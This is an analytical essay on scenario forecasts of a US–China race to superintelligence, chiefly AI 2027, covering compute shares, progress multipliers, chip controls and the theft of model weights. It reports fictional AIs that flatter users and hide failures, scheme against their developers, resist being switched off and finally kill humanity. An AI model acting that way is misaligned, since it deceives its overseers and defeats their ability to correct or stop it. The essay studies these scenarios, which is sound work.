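# Scenario forecasts of a US–China race to superintelligence: theft, strikes, Taiwan, treaties and endings

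## What the scenarios are and how they were written

A scenario forecast is a dated, step-by-step story about one future its authors consider plausible, with numbers that readers can later check. Since 2025, several groups have written them to explore how American and Chinese AI projects might race to superintelligence, an AI system much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The best known is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. US Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), and later scenarios have borrowed its characters and opening.

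Most of the stories depend on what researchers call an intelligence explosion. AI systems become good enough at programming and research to do much of the work of improving AI, the improved systems do that work faster still, and progress that used to take years takes weeks. A lead of a few months normally matters little, but during an intelligence explosion it might let one country blind the other's defences. Each government therefore has reasons to steal, sabotage or bargain, and the companies have a reason to keep rushing despite signs that they are losing control of their AI.

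### A story as a forecast

A scenario writer has to answer hundreds of questions at once and make the answers fit together, whereas a forecaster who works with probabilities takes one question at a time and might give a 50% chance that AI will automate programming before 2030. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues, who wrote *AI 2027*, think a scenario is worth the effort because describing the whole picture made them notice connections they had missed, and because concrete claims let people judge years later who was right.

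A scenario with many steps is very unlikely to happen in full. If it has twenty steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once all the earlier ones have, the chance of the complete story is 0.8^20, or a little over 1%. A scenario can be a good forecast and still go wrong somewhere, so a reader has to ask which steps the others depend on.

In a war game, or tabletop exercise, participants create the story together by playing governments, companies and AIs in an imagined crisis, and a different group will reach a different outcome. Planners in business and climate science usually write several alternative futures. CFG, a European think tank, cites Shell's energy scenarios and the UN climate panel's socio-economic pathways as examples, and contrasts them with the single detailed path written in 2021 by Daniel Kokotajlo, who was later lead author of *AI 2027*.

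Kokotajlo was more concerned to keep his work distinct from fiction. In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo (2021) argued that most authors write their stories backwards, starting with an idea of the ending and arranging events to reach it, whereas real events run from past to future and aren't designed to entertain anyone or prove a point. To avoid writing backwards, he wrote a history of 2022, took it as given, wrote 2023 on top of it, and continued this way to 2026. He admitted making up a good deal to add detail. He also asked anyone who wanted to hold the errors against him to show an equally detailed story of their own from 2021.

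That post appeared on 6 August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, and its reputation explains much of the attention that *AI 2027* received. The AI Futures Project credits it with foreseeing chain-of-thought reasoning (models that write out their steps before answering), American export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the sequel and so is not a neutral judge, lists some misses in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Kokotajlo expected the chip controls in 2024, but they came in late 2022. AI beat humans at the board game Diplomacy three years earlier than he predicted. The expected wave of AI propaganda did not arrive. This last miss is significant because *What 2026 looks like* has long passages on propaganda and ends with an internet split into four territories, each with its own censors. Kokotajlo predicted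 the technology better than its political effects, which matters for forecasts of a contest between two governments.

OpenAI hired him about a year later, and he didn't continue the scenario past 2026, as he had promised, until after he left in 2024. In June of that year Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long series of essays. Aschenbrenner extrapolated trends in computing power and algorithms to argue that AI could plausibly do an AI researcher's job by 2027. He warned that American laboratories were highly vulnerable to Chinese espionage and expected the US government to take charge of a superintelligence project. The essays don't tell a story, but they contain most of the elements of the later scenarios.

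### The four main texts

*AI 2027* is a prediction. Its authors say on the front page that they aim for accuracy and are not recommending anything. Kokotajlo wrote the content with Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting programme; Thomas Larsen, who had founded an AI policy advocacy group; and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student who specialises in forecasting AI chip production and use. Alexander then rewrote the text to make it readable.

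The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a sequel to *AI 2027* that changes two main assumptions. Its author, who signs the commentary as Steven, wrote it in a training programme for AI safety researchers. The leading American company, which is far enough ahead to dominate in *AI 2027*, now has two strong competitors only a month behind. The dangerous AI also fights back, because Steven thought it implausible that humans could switch it off without resistance, as they do in one ending of *AI 2027*. Among the smaller changes, the US government is a little more competent and it is slightly easier to give an AI the intended goals. Steven kept the original calendar so that the effect of the two main changes would stay visible. The scenario is a conditional forecast. Kokotajlo, commenting on it, found the pace of events a bit too fast and a bit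 too optimistic, but said that similar things happen quite often in his group's exercises.

The American AI company Anthropic published *2028* (in full, "2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership") on 14 May 2026 to argue for a policy. It describes two versions of a single year, with no dated steps leading up to them, so it fits the definition of a scenario forecast only loosely. In one scenario, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones because Washington has tightened its controls on chip exports and cracked down on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. In the other, Washington has done neither, and China is a few months behind. Neither scenario includes a war or an AI that escapes human control. Anthropic also objects to the word "race" because it sees no finish line after which one side has won for good. The company has a commercial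 interest in the policies it recommends, because Chinese laboratories distil its models. That does not make the argument wrong, but the scenarios illustrate it and give little independent evidence for it.

The last of the four, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is a recommendation. The AI Futures Project released it on 9 July 2026. Larsen, Dean, Lifland and Kokotajlo from the earlier team wrote it with Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt, according to a discussion thread on the Effective Altruism Forum (Tremlett 2026). In its announcement, the group says the United States and China should make a deal that delays superintelligence until 2040. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal.

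Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the scenario assumes America chooses wisely, but has China and everyone else behave as they really would, which includes trying to cheat. The scenario therefore still forecasts how other countries would respond, and a critic can dispute the forecast of China's response while accepting that the American choices are wishful. Alexander contributed some of the writing but stayed off the list of authors, partly to be free to discuss the plan in his own way. Kokotajlo told Axios that it makes sense to recommend what would actually be good even if the audience probably won't listen.

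### How the authors made *AI 2027*

The team followed the 2021 rule, writing the period up to mid-2025 and then each period after it, asking what would happen next, until they reached an ending. They added one step, which was to discard the draft and start again. They say they were not aiming for any particular ending. The one they reached, in which AI kills everyone, is now the "race" ending.

The authors wrote the "slowdown" ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. They went back to the branching point and wrote down what they thought most likely to leave humans in control, and the ending went through several versions. By the test Kokotajlo set in 2021, it was written backwards, because the authors knew roughly where it had to finish. The two endings therefore do not have equal standing as predictions, even though the website presents them as a choice between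 two buttons. The authors prefer the slowdown to the race, but they did not mean it as advice and do not endorse many of the decisions in it.

Numbers for the early chapters came mostly from extending trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores, and the group explained its reasoning in research supplements. Another firm, FutureSearch, independently forecast timelines, the speed of progress and revenue. More than 100 people commented on drafts, including dozens of specialists in AI governance and technical work. The group also offered $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing its mind on an important forecast, and $2,500 for writing a good rival scenario.

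The scenario's politics rely on tabletop exercises, about 25 according to its main page. The AI Futures Project elsewhere gives "more than a dozen" and "over 30", perhaps because it kept running them. A session lasts four hours and has 8 to 14 players. Past participants include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. Most sessions end with someone building superintelligence. Every session includes cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few have escalated to a full world war.

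These exercises are weaker evidence than one might expect from how many have been run. The version the group offers to the public starts in April 2027 of the story, when an American company has just automated programming and China has already stolen the AI. It can therefore show how people act after a theft, but not that a theft is likely. The organisers also supply the premises, so some agreement between the exercises and the scenario is to be expected.

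The group chose that starting date because it is the last moment in the story that feels to them "anywhere close to a robust prediction". In the scenario itself, they say their confidence drops even earlier, at the end of 2026, when AI begins to speed up AI research and extrapolating straight trend lines is no longer reliable. Most of the dealings between Washington and Beijing come after both dates.

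### Why the story is set in 2027

The title has misled many readers about what the authors believed. When they published, 2027 was their modal (single most likely) year, but not their median, the year by which they put the chance at 50%.

An invented example shows how the mode and the median can differ. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 10% to 2029, and spreads the other 45% thinly over the decades that follow. The mode is 2027, the most likely single year. The median is 2029, because the cumulative probability is 30% at the end of 2027 and 45% at the end of 2028, and passes 50% during 2029. Forecasts of new technology often have this lopsided shape, because an invention can arrive much later than expected but only a little earlier.

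Alexander reports on Astral Codex Ten that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 between the start of the project in summer 2024 and publication. Others on the team had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s, and Lifland's median for an AI that fully automates programming was 2030. They left the story in 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and, Alexander adds, because it would have been annoying to change. He suggests reading it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning there is roughly a one-in-five chance of things going at least that quickly. In November 2025 the team added a similar note at the top of the website. They have also revised their dates since publication.

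Over the course of 2027, the AIs in the story go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at everything. This pace was roughly the authors' median guess, though they thought it could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster. Steven argues in the sequel that the pace shapes events more than the start date does, and that much the same things would happen if the story began in 2030 or 2035. That seems right for events inside the companies but less convincing for the rivalry between states, because a delay of several years would give China time to build chip factories and American companies time to improve their security.

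### Terms and characters

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called the model weights. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the AI. In *AI 2027*, China steals a model whose weights take up a few terabytes, which is small enough to copy, whereas the chips needed to run it fill buildings. Compute is the computing power available for training and running AI, and it comes mostly from specialised chips. One way to measure it is to count the arithmetic operations in a training run. Training GPT-4 took about 2×10²⁵ operations, and training the best public model at the start of the story took 10²⁷, fifty times as many.

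Better algorithms are the other source of progress. The progress multiplier measures how much AI helps in finding them. It is the number of times faster a company improves its algorithms with AI help than without it. At a multiplier of 1.5, one week brings as much algorithmic progress as a week and a half of unaided work.

An AI is misaligned when it pursues goals other than those its developers meant to give it. In the story, as in reality, developers write a document describing how the AI should behave and train the model to follow it, but they cannot reliably check what it has learned. Training rewards whatever looks good to the graders, so an AI may learn to flatter its users and cover up its failures, which already counts as misalignment. The authors use "adversarially misaligned" for the worse case of an AI that understands that its aims differ from the company's and schemes to achieve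 them.

The main actors in *AI 2027* are mostly institutions and AI systems. The leading American company is OpenBrain, which is fictional to avoid singling out a real company. Its domestic rivals are three to nine months behind. DeepCent is its Chinese counterpart. From 2026 the Chinese government gathers its chips and researchers around DeepCent in a Centralized Development Zone (CDZ), a guarded site at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. An unnamed US President and an unnamed Chinese General Secretary make their governments' decisions.

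OpenBrain's AI systems run from Agent-0, its latest public model in late 2025, to Agent-5. Agent-3 is the first superhuman coder, able to do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but faster and more cheaply. Agent-4 surpasses every human at AI research and is the first to work against its makers. In the slowdown ending, a line of more transparent systems, Safer-1 to Safer-4, replaces Agent-4. An Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials makes the decision that determines which of the two endings follows.

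The sequel keeps OpenBrain, DeepCent and the Agents and adds two American companies, NeuroMorph, whose AI is Neuro, and Elaris Labs, whose AI is Elara. DeepCent's systems there are Deep-1 and Deep-2. Consensus-1 is an AI that the American and Chinese AIs design together to enforce a treaty.

### The story up to the vote

| Date | Events in *AI 2027* |
|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | The first AI agents go on sale; they impress in demonstrations and bungle many real tasks. |
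| Late 2025 | OpenBrain builds the largest data centres in the world and trains Agent-1 to help with AI research. |
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50% faster. |
| Mid-2026 | China starts to nationalise its AI research and sets up the CDZ. |
| Late 2026 | OpenBrain releases the cheaper Agent-1-mini; AI takes some jobs, and 10,000 people protest in Washington. |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 triples the pace of algorithmic progress; OpenBrain keeps it in-house. |
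| February 2027 | China steals Agent-2's weights; American cyberattacks on DeepCent in reply do little damage. |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 automates programming, and OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it. |
| April 2027 | The safety team tries to align Agent-3 and cannot tell whether it has succeeded. |
| May 2027 | The White House concludes that human-level AI is imminent and tightens security at OpenBrain. |
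| June 2027 | The progress multiplier reaches 10; most human researchers can no longer contribute. |
| July 2027 | OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini to the public, and hiring of new programmers nearly stops. |
| August 2027 | Washington draws up plans for strikes on Chinese data centres and studies a treaty; China is two months behind. |
| September 2027 | OpenBrain builds Agent-4, and its researchers find signs that the AI is working against them. |
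| October 2027 | The press gets hold of their memo; the new Oversight Committee votes on whether to go on using Agent-4. |

In the race ending of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Later AIs win the government's trust, build a robot economy and then kill all humans with a bioweapon. In the slowdown ending, as the AI Futures Project summarises it, OpenBrain returns to AI that people can monitor and eventually builds a superintelligence loyal to the committee. The committee uses its power largely for good and strikes a bargain with China's misaligned AI.

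## How the scenarios measure the American lead over China

*AI 2027* follows its race with two numbers, each side's share of the world's AI compute and the progress multiplier. Compute limits how many experiments a company can run and how many copies of its AI it can put to work. China's share of compute hardly changes during the story, but OpenBrain's multiplier climbs from 1.5 to 50 in less than two years. The AI Futures Project gives these figures along the way:

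| Date | OpenBrain's multiplier | Compute | China's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | – | – |
| Mid-2026 | – | China has 12% of the world total | DeepCent is about six months behind |
| January 2027 | 3 | – | – |
| February 2027 | – | OpenBrain has twice as much as DeepCent | China steals Agent-2 |
| March 2027 | 4 | – | – |
| June 2027 | 10 | – | – |
| August 2027 | 25 | China 10%, OpenBrain 20%, all US companies together 70% | DeepCent has a multiplier of 10 and is two months behind |
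| September 2027 | 50 | – | DeepCent is still two months behind |

### Who has the chips

The shares come from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a research supplement that counts compute in H100-equivalents. The H100 was the standard high-end Nvidia chip of 2024, and a chip that does arithmetic twice as fast counts as two. Dean expected the world's stock to grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. He also expected the leading company's share to rise from about 5% at the end of 2024 to between 15% and 20%. Together, these trends would increase that company's compute 3.4-fold a year, or roughly 40-fold in three years.

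China's share of compute stays at about 12% in this forecast. By the scenario's mid-2026, that amounts to 3 million H100-equivalents, twice as many as a year earlier. Of the 1.5 million added, the AI Futures Project estimates in a note to the scenario that about 800,000 come from Huawei's own chips, 450,000 from smuggled Nvidia chips and 250,000 from legal imports. Nearly half the increase therefore depends on American export controls and how well officials enforce them.

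China's 10% share of world compute in August 2027 is slightly worse for China than Dean's forecast, and DeepCent may not have all of it. The main text says that almost all Chinese compute now works for DeepCent, but a note puts 60% of China's compute in the Centralized Development Zone and another 15% with DeepCent elsewhere. That would give DeepCent 7.5% of the world total, compared with OpenBrain's 20%.

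These shares can be compared with estimates of real computing capacity. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that chipmakers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running. Dean had forecast 18 million. For China, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up chip shipments, smuggling reports, domestic production and rented Western cloud capacity, and reached 2.7 million. A second ChinaTalk writer, who had not seen that result, estimated how much compute China's AI workloads need and got 2.8 million. The writer warned that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

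Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* implies a lower total for China, of about 2 million H100-equivalents. Its median estimate in April 2026 was that smugglers had brought in 660,000 by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute. These totals are between 10% and 14% of the world's compute, based on the 20 million sold, so the scenario's 12% looks about right, though the uncertainty is still large. Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips alone runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and part of ChinaTalk's total sits in foreign data centres that Washington could close to Chinese customers. Counting in H100-equivalents also overstates China's position, because its chips are on average of lower quality, of many different types and harder to link together.

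Ownership of AI compute is more lopsided than a reader of the scenario might guess. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, which credits Google with about a quarter of the world total. But owning chips is different from using them to develop advanced AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents, under a quarter of the compute in operation, and Google DeepMind used a little less than half of Google's compute. No developer had a share close to OpenBrain's 20% at the end of 2025.

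### What the multiplier does to a lead

The multiplier applies only to algorithms. *AI 2027* attributes about half of ordinary AI progress to better algorithms and the other half to growing compute. AI researchers can't do much to speed up compute growth in the short run, because someone still has to build the chips. So if the multiplier is *m*, overall progress is (*m* + 1)/2 times as fast as usual. At a multiplier of 10 that is 5.5, which *AI 2027* rounds to 5. At 25 it is 13.

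A lead of a given length therefore represents more research as the multiplier rises. In mid-2026 DeepCent is six months behind, and with a multiplier of about 1.5 OpenBrain does nine months of ordinary algorithmic research in that time. By August 2027 the stolen model has helped cut the gap to two months. But with a multiplier of 25, OpenBrain does 50 months of ordinary algorithmic research in those two months, so China is further behind in research than it was in mid-2026.

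Fifty months somewhat overstates DeepCent's current lag, because OpenBrain's multiplier was only 10 in June. If the multiplier grew at a steady rate from 10 to 25, OpenBrain did about 33 months of ordinary research between June and August. It will do another 50 months' worth over the next two months even if the multiplier stays at 25. Those two months will bring 26 months of ordinary progress if we count compute as well as algorithms.

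DeepCent's multiplier of 10 in August matches OpenBrain's in June, so with equal resources DeepCent would stay two months behind. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines every company's multiplier as if the company had OpenBrain's staff and chips, so DeepCent's 10 reflects the quality of its AI but not its shortage of compute. Once the shortage is included, the scenario has DeepCent moving at half OpenBrain's pace, and its authors expect the gap to lengthen.

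### Why two months looks decisive

In the race ending, OpenBrain has an AI that surpasses the best human AI researchers in August, one that is vastly better than them in November, and superintelligence in December. A rival two months behind would face the December system with the equivalent of OpenBrain's October system. American defence officials in the story wonder whether a six-month lead in cyberwarfare could leave an opponent blind and defenceless, and Chinese leaders, who are behind, reach much the same conclusion. If they are right, China's position gets worse every week it waits. The United States can't pause for more than two months without giving up first place, the argument the Oversight Committee hears in October.

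The multipliers behind this reasoning rest on thin evidence. For a superhuman coder, Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that writing code becomes about 100 times faster, but that researchers still have to wait for experiments to finish and think about the results. They guess separately how much the company would gain by concentrating its chips on the best project, running smaller experiments, wasting less compute and designing richer tests. They also allow for the blind spots of a workforce of identical copies. Multiplied together, the guesses give 5.8, and they settle on 5. (The story uses 4.)

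The same method gives 417 for an AI that can also choose which experiments to run. Kokotajlo and Lifland drop that figure because it feels too high, and turn to surveys. If every researcher worked 30 times faster with the same chips, each would have a thirtieth of the compute per hour of thought. Partly from an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, they estimate that this shortage would cut progress to 22% of what it would otherwise be, so research would go about 7 times faster (30 × 0.22) rather than 30. They multiply this by 3 for the larger number of workers and by 2.5 for making everyone as good as the best, then roughly halve it because the copies all think alike. The result is 26, with a 90% range of 8 to 139.

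That range matters more than the central number. At the low end of 8, a two-month lead is worth 16 months of ordinary algorithmic research, and at the high end of 139 it is worth 23 years. Another estimate, based on interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies, is 24. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both calculations use the same factor of 2.5, which comes from a survey of eight of the authors' friends. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's original model had, largely because the group now expected less help from AI before that point.

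Diminishing returns could also shrink the lead. Kokotajlo and Lifland ask how many times the value of an AI's research work doubles when the total effort spent on improving algorithms doubles. If the answer is above one, each round of improvement comes faster than the last, but if it is below one, progress slows and a follower has time to catch up. They estimate it at about 4. Tom Davidson, whose earlier model they borrow from, put it at 2 in 2022 and later at 1.2. Kokotajlo and Lifland report that other critics think it is near or below one after allowing for the compute and data that experiments need.

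Much of this disagreement is about what to count. Davidson mainly measures how much less compute a new algorithm needs to match an old result, then doubles his estimate to allow for new abilities. Kokotajlo and Lifland think that allowance is too small, since old algorithms might never reach some of the new results with any amount of compute. Their point is fair, but it makes the estimate depend more on a guess about new abilities and less on compute savings, which researchers can measure.

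Even a very high multiplier stops producing gains once research reaches its limits. The scenario's example is a multiplier of 100 applied to the cost of training a model like GPT-4. If the cost normally halves every year, it would now halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before research reached its limits, which would take 18 to 37 days. A rival that reached the same limits two months later would be only two months behind. Whether that lead decided anything would depend on how quickly the leader could put its AI to use. Hacking needs little beyond chips and a network connection, while new weapons need factories and testing.

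### A lead that nobody can spend

In the AI Futures Project's 2026 sequel to *AI 2027*, the American lead is longer at the start but harder to use for safety work. DeepCent is over six months behind in early 2027, but NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs are only one month behind OpenBrain. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain could in principle use some of its lead over China to work on safety. In the sequel, any company that stops for a month loses first place to a domestic rival, so none feels safe enough to slow down, even with a comfortable national lead.

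The sequel also makes compute look less decisive. Elaris has more of it than its rivals, yet falls further behind OpenBrain for a time because its AI reasons in text that people can read, which is less efficient. By November 2027, after a second theft, China is ahead, a reversal that the chip shares in the story can't explain.

### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

Anthropic's *2028* measures the lead in calendar months rather than with a multiplier, and makes it depend almost entirely on compute. In its first scenario, the American lead is 12 to 24 months and still growing, because Washington also restricts chipmaking equipment and makes it harder for Chinese companies to smuggle American chips or use them remotely abroad. An American company releases a much more capable model in 2028, and China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Most of the world runs on American AI, and the United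 States can use its position to bargain with Beijing over AI safety and trade.

In the second scenario, the American lead is only a few months, and Anthropic thinks China could gain the advantage in practice because the state pushes companies and the armed forces to adopt AI quickly. Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap data centres across the poorer half of the world, using older chips they can spare because American chips serve the Chinese market. Chinese hackers use AI to break into more American infrastructure.

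Anthropic argues that chips would make so much difference because compute leads to better algorithms as well as bigger models. A company with more chips can run more experiments and, as AI does more of the research, more AI researchers. *AI 2027* relies on the same feedback loop. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites an estimate that, with tighter controls, the United States would have about 11 times China's compute. In *AI 2027*, the ratio in August 2027 is 7 to 1.

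The 12 to 24 months are harder to justify, and Anthropic offers no calculation for them. If smuggled chips are a third of China's compute, as Epoch AI estimates, stopping all smuggling would cut China's share of the world total from 10–14% to about 7–10%. That would hurt China, but it seems too little to double or triple the lead by itself. The rest of the increase would have to come from ending remote access and distillation, and nobody has published a good estimate of how many months either would add.

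### Ding's objections

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who translates Chinese writing on AI, answered about two weeks later in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, which lists seven assumptions he considers unfounded.

Ding's best argument is that countries are slow to put a new technology to use. He studied more than ten technologies with very wide uses and found that they took decades to change economies and armies, whereas Anthropic says a government could field a new military ability within weeks of a model acquiring it. Electricity, for instance, transformed armed forces slowly, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. Ding also points to a recent OpenAI experiment in which AI wrote all the code for a product. The three engineers in charge spent every Friday for a time cleaning up bad output and had to redesign their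 own jobs around supervising the AI, and a whole army would take longer to adapt.

If Ding is right, the case for export controls also changes. The controls encourage China to build its own chip industry. This drawback develops slowly, so it matters little if the contest is over by 2028 but a great deal if AI takes ten years or more to affect national power.

Ding also doubts that China would adopt AI faster than the United States, since the share of businesses using cloud computing is half as large in China. This weakens Anthropic's second scenario, which depends on China turning slightly weaker models into a practical advantage. He rejects the choice between two futures because products mix American and Chinese parts. The American company Perplexity, for example, offers its subscribers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. He adds that a China that keeps pace in AI would not necessarily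 spread repression around the world, just as the internet did not spread democracy.

Other objections are weaker. Ding mocks Anthropic for moving its deadline to 2028, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had predicted transformative AI for 2026 or 2027. But Anthropic describes such AI as having arrived by 2028, which is consistent with the earlier prediction. On distillation, he points to Anthropic's own $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books, which has no bearing on how much Chinese laboratories copy. He concedes that China's rules on software flaws, although vague, might give the government early access to a model that finds them.

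Last, Ding responds to Anthropic's claim that a close race makes companies careless. He cites a theoretical paper in which adding competitors increases the danger when capability is low but reduces it when capability is higher. That result is about the number of teams, so it does not settle whether a long lead is safer than a short one. His stronger argument is that harsher chip controls would make it harder to get Chinese cooperation on safety, a drawback Anthropic does not consider.

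His evidence on slow adoption applies less to *AI 2027* than to Anthropic's paper. In *AI 2027*, the lead first helps a company use AI to improve AI, which doesn't require an army or economy to reorganise. His evidence does apply later in the story, when officials assume that a better model will quickly become a military advantage.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, according to Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single scale. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months. Epoch AI also found that between January and May 2026 the best models with downloadable weights were four months, or 8 points, behind the best closed models. This second gap is only a rough guide to China's position, because Chinese laboratories publish many of their models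 but have begun to keep the best ones closed.

The second gap's size in points doesn't quite match its size in months. Epoch AI calculates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take about seven months. The frontier probably rose faster than that in early 2026, so the same 8 points took less time.

The measured gap also depends on the method, because companies release models at intervals and two models rarely get the same score. Matching a Chinese model with the next better American one makes the gap look short, and matching it with the next worse one, which came out earlier, makes it look long. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 prefers to draw a smooth line through each country's results and measure the distance between the lines.

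Percentages are even less useful, because a gap of a few percent on a test score can look like a tie but take months to close. Caixin Global (2026) reported from Stanford University's AI Index that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had narrowed to 2.7%. On Epoch AI's scale, the 8-point gap is only 5% of the score of a leading model from December 2025, which was about 152.

The best estimate for 2026 is therefore a gap of roughly four to seven months, which fits the six months that *AI 2027* forecast for the middle of the year. This estimate covers only released models. The Chinese company DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 in January 2025, a month after o1's release, but *AI 2027* judged the true gap to be wider because OpenAI had probably had a similar model in-house for some months. Released models would understate the gap even more in the race that *AI 2027* describes, where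 OpenBrain keeps its strongest AI to itself.

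## The theft of model weights

In *AI 2027*, China catches up mainly by stealing the weights of Agent-2, which its spies and hackers do in February 2027. By August, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain instead of six. The shorter gap makes a pause look far more dangerous to the Americans who vote on it in October, so much of the plot depends on whether the theft is plausible.

### Steal now or wait

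By mid-2026 in the story, Chinese spies regularly steal algorithmic secrets from OpenBrain. The weights are harder to steal because they fill several terabytes on a well-guarded server. Chinese intelligence officers think they can get them, but perhaps only once, since OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. China's leaders have to decide whether to take Agent-1 now or wait for a better model that they may be unable to steal.

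The AI Futures Project doesn't quantify this choice, but its story includes enough figures for a rough calculation. Agent-1 at first makes algorithmic research 50% faster, while Agent-2 makes it 200% faster. If the value of a theft is proportional to the gain in speed, Agent-2 is worth four times as much as Agent-1. If China can make only one attempt, it should wait as long as its later chance of success is more than a quarter of its present chance. For example, hackers with an 80% chance of stealing Agent-1 should wait unless they expect their chance of stealing Agent-2 to be below 20%.

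This leaves out the roughly eight months in which China could have used a stolen Agent-1. Waiting still looks sensible, because DeepCent was only six months behind and would soon have had something similar. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), another supplement to the scenario, gives DeepCent's own AI a multiplier of 1.5 by December 2026, the same as OpenBrain's in early 2026.

The choice between stealing Agent-2 in February and waiting for Agent-3 is closer. Agent-3 arrives a month later and makes research four times as fast, a gain of 300%, compared with 200% for Agent-2. Waiting would make sense only if the chance of a successful theft stayed above two-thirds of its February level. Chinese leaders have good reason to doubt that it will, because the US President has just told OpenBrain to tighten its security.

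### The theft

The only people who know what Agent-2 can do are OpenBrain's leaders and security staff, the team working on the model, a few dozen American officials and China's spies. In February OpenBrain presents it to the government, whose officials care most about its hacking ability. Agent-2 is slightly worse at hacking than the best humans, but OpenBrain can run thousands of copies at once. The President decides against nationalising the company and only adds security requirements to its defence contract.

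They come too late, because China's leaders have also recognised Agent-2's importance and order the theft. The operation relies on the legitimate access of an employee, who may be willing, under pressure or unaware of what is happening. The thieves choose speed over secrecy and copy a file of about three terabytes in under two hours. A copy of Agent-1 that monitors network traffic spots the transfer and alerts the company's leaders, who tell the White House. Russia also tries to steal the model but fails, because it started late and didn't get people into the right places.

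### Security levels

OpenBrain's defences are two security levels below what it would need to stop such an attack. The levels come from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND. Each level describes the strongest kind of attacker that a company can keep out. Dean counts a company as having reached a level if it has a 95% chance of stopping that kind of attacker from stealing its best model in under two months.

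| Level | Attacker | Attacker's resources | When OpenBrain's weights reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 and several days | Before the story begins |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks | Up to $10,000 and several weeks | Before the story begins |
| SL3 | Major criminal groups and disloyal employees | Up to $1 million, about 10 experienced people | Mid-2026 |
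| SL4 | States, in a routine operation | Up to $10 million, about 100 people | August 2027 |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in a top-priority operation | Up to $1 billion, about 1,000 people | December 2027 |

Dean thought OpenAI and Anthropic were still at SL2 in late 2024, mainly because he assumed around 1,000 employees could work with the weights. Google, an older and larger company, might already have been at SL3. OpenBrain's security team is capable and makes up about 5% of the staff, but in early 2026 it mostly can't impose rules that would slow research.

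### What the theft buys

China gets a copy of the world's best AI without having to discover the methods behind it or pay for the training. But it doesn't get the chips to run the model, and DeepCent, which has half as much compute as OpenBrain, first has to work out how to run Agent-2 efficiently.

The stolen copy also goes out of date. OpenBrain updates Agent-2 every day, while the thieves have only the version they took. DeepCent trains that version further but never gets the weights of Agent-3, because the file is larger and OpenBrain has closed many of the fast internet connections out of its data centres. Closing them barely slows research, so OpenBrain could have done it before the theft. The story's explanation, that managers put research ahead of security until something went wrong, is believable, but it means the theft was far from inevitable.

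Algorithmic secrets are much harder to protect than weights. By Dean's figures, a thief has to move about two terabytes a month to steal weights but only a kilobyte to steal valuable ideas, which is two billion times less (Dean writes "a million"). *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's scale to such ideas and identifies 44 ways to steal or leak them. Researchers carry the ideas in their heads and may give them away in a conversation or a conference talk. Experts consulted for the paper thought that such human weaknesses would help even an amateur attacker. Protection at the scale's top two levels might require isolated rooms, government vetting and limits on where researchers travel and whom they talk to, and some of it might be impossible without government help.

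### What changes at OpenBrain

After the theft, the White House puts military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team. The President retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, and both countries move forces around Taiwan. By May, everyone who works on OpenBrain's models has two months to get a security clearance. Most get one in time, but some foreigners, people with suspect political views and people sympathetic to AI safety lose their access or their jobs, the last group because officials fear they will talk to outsiders.

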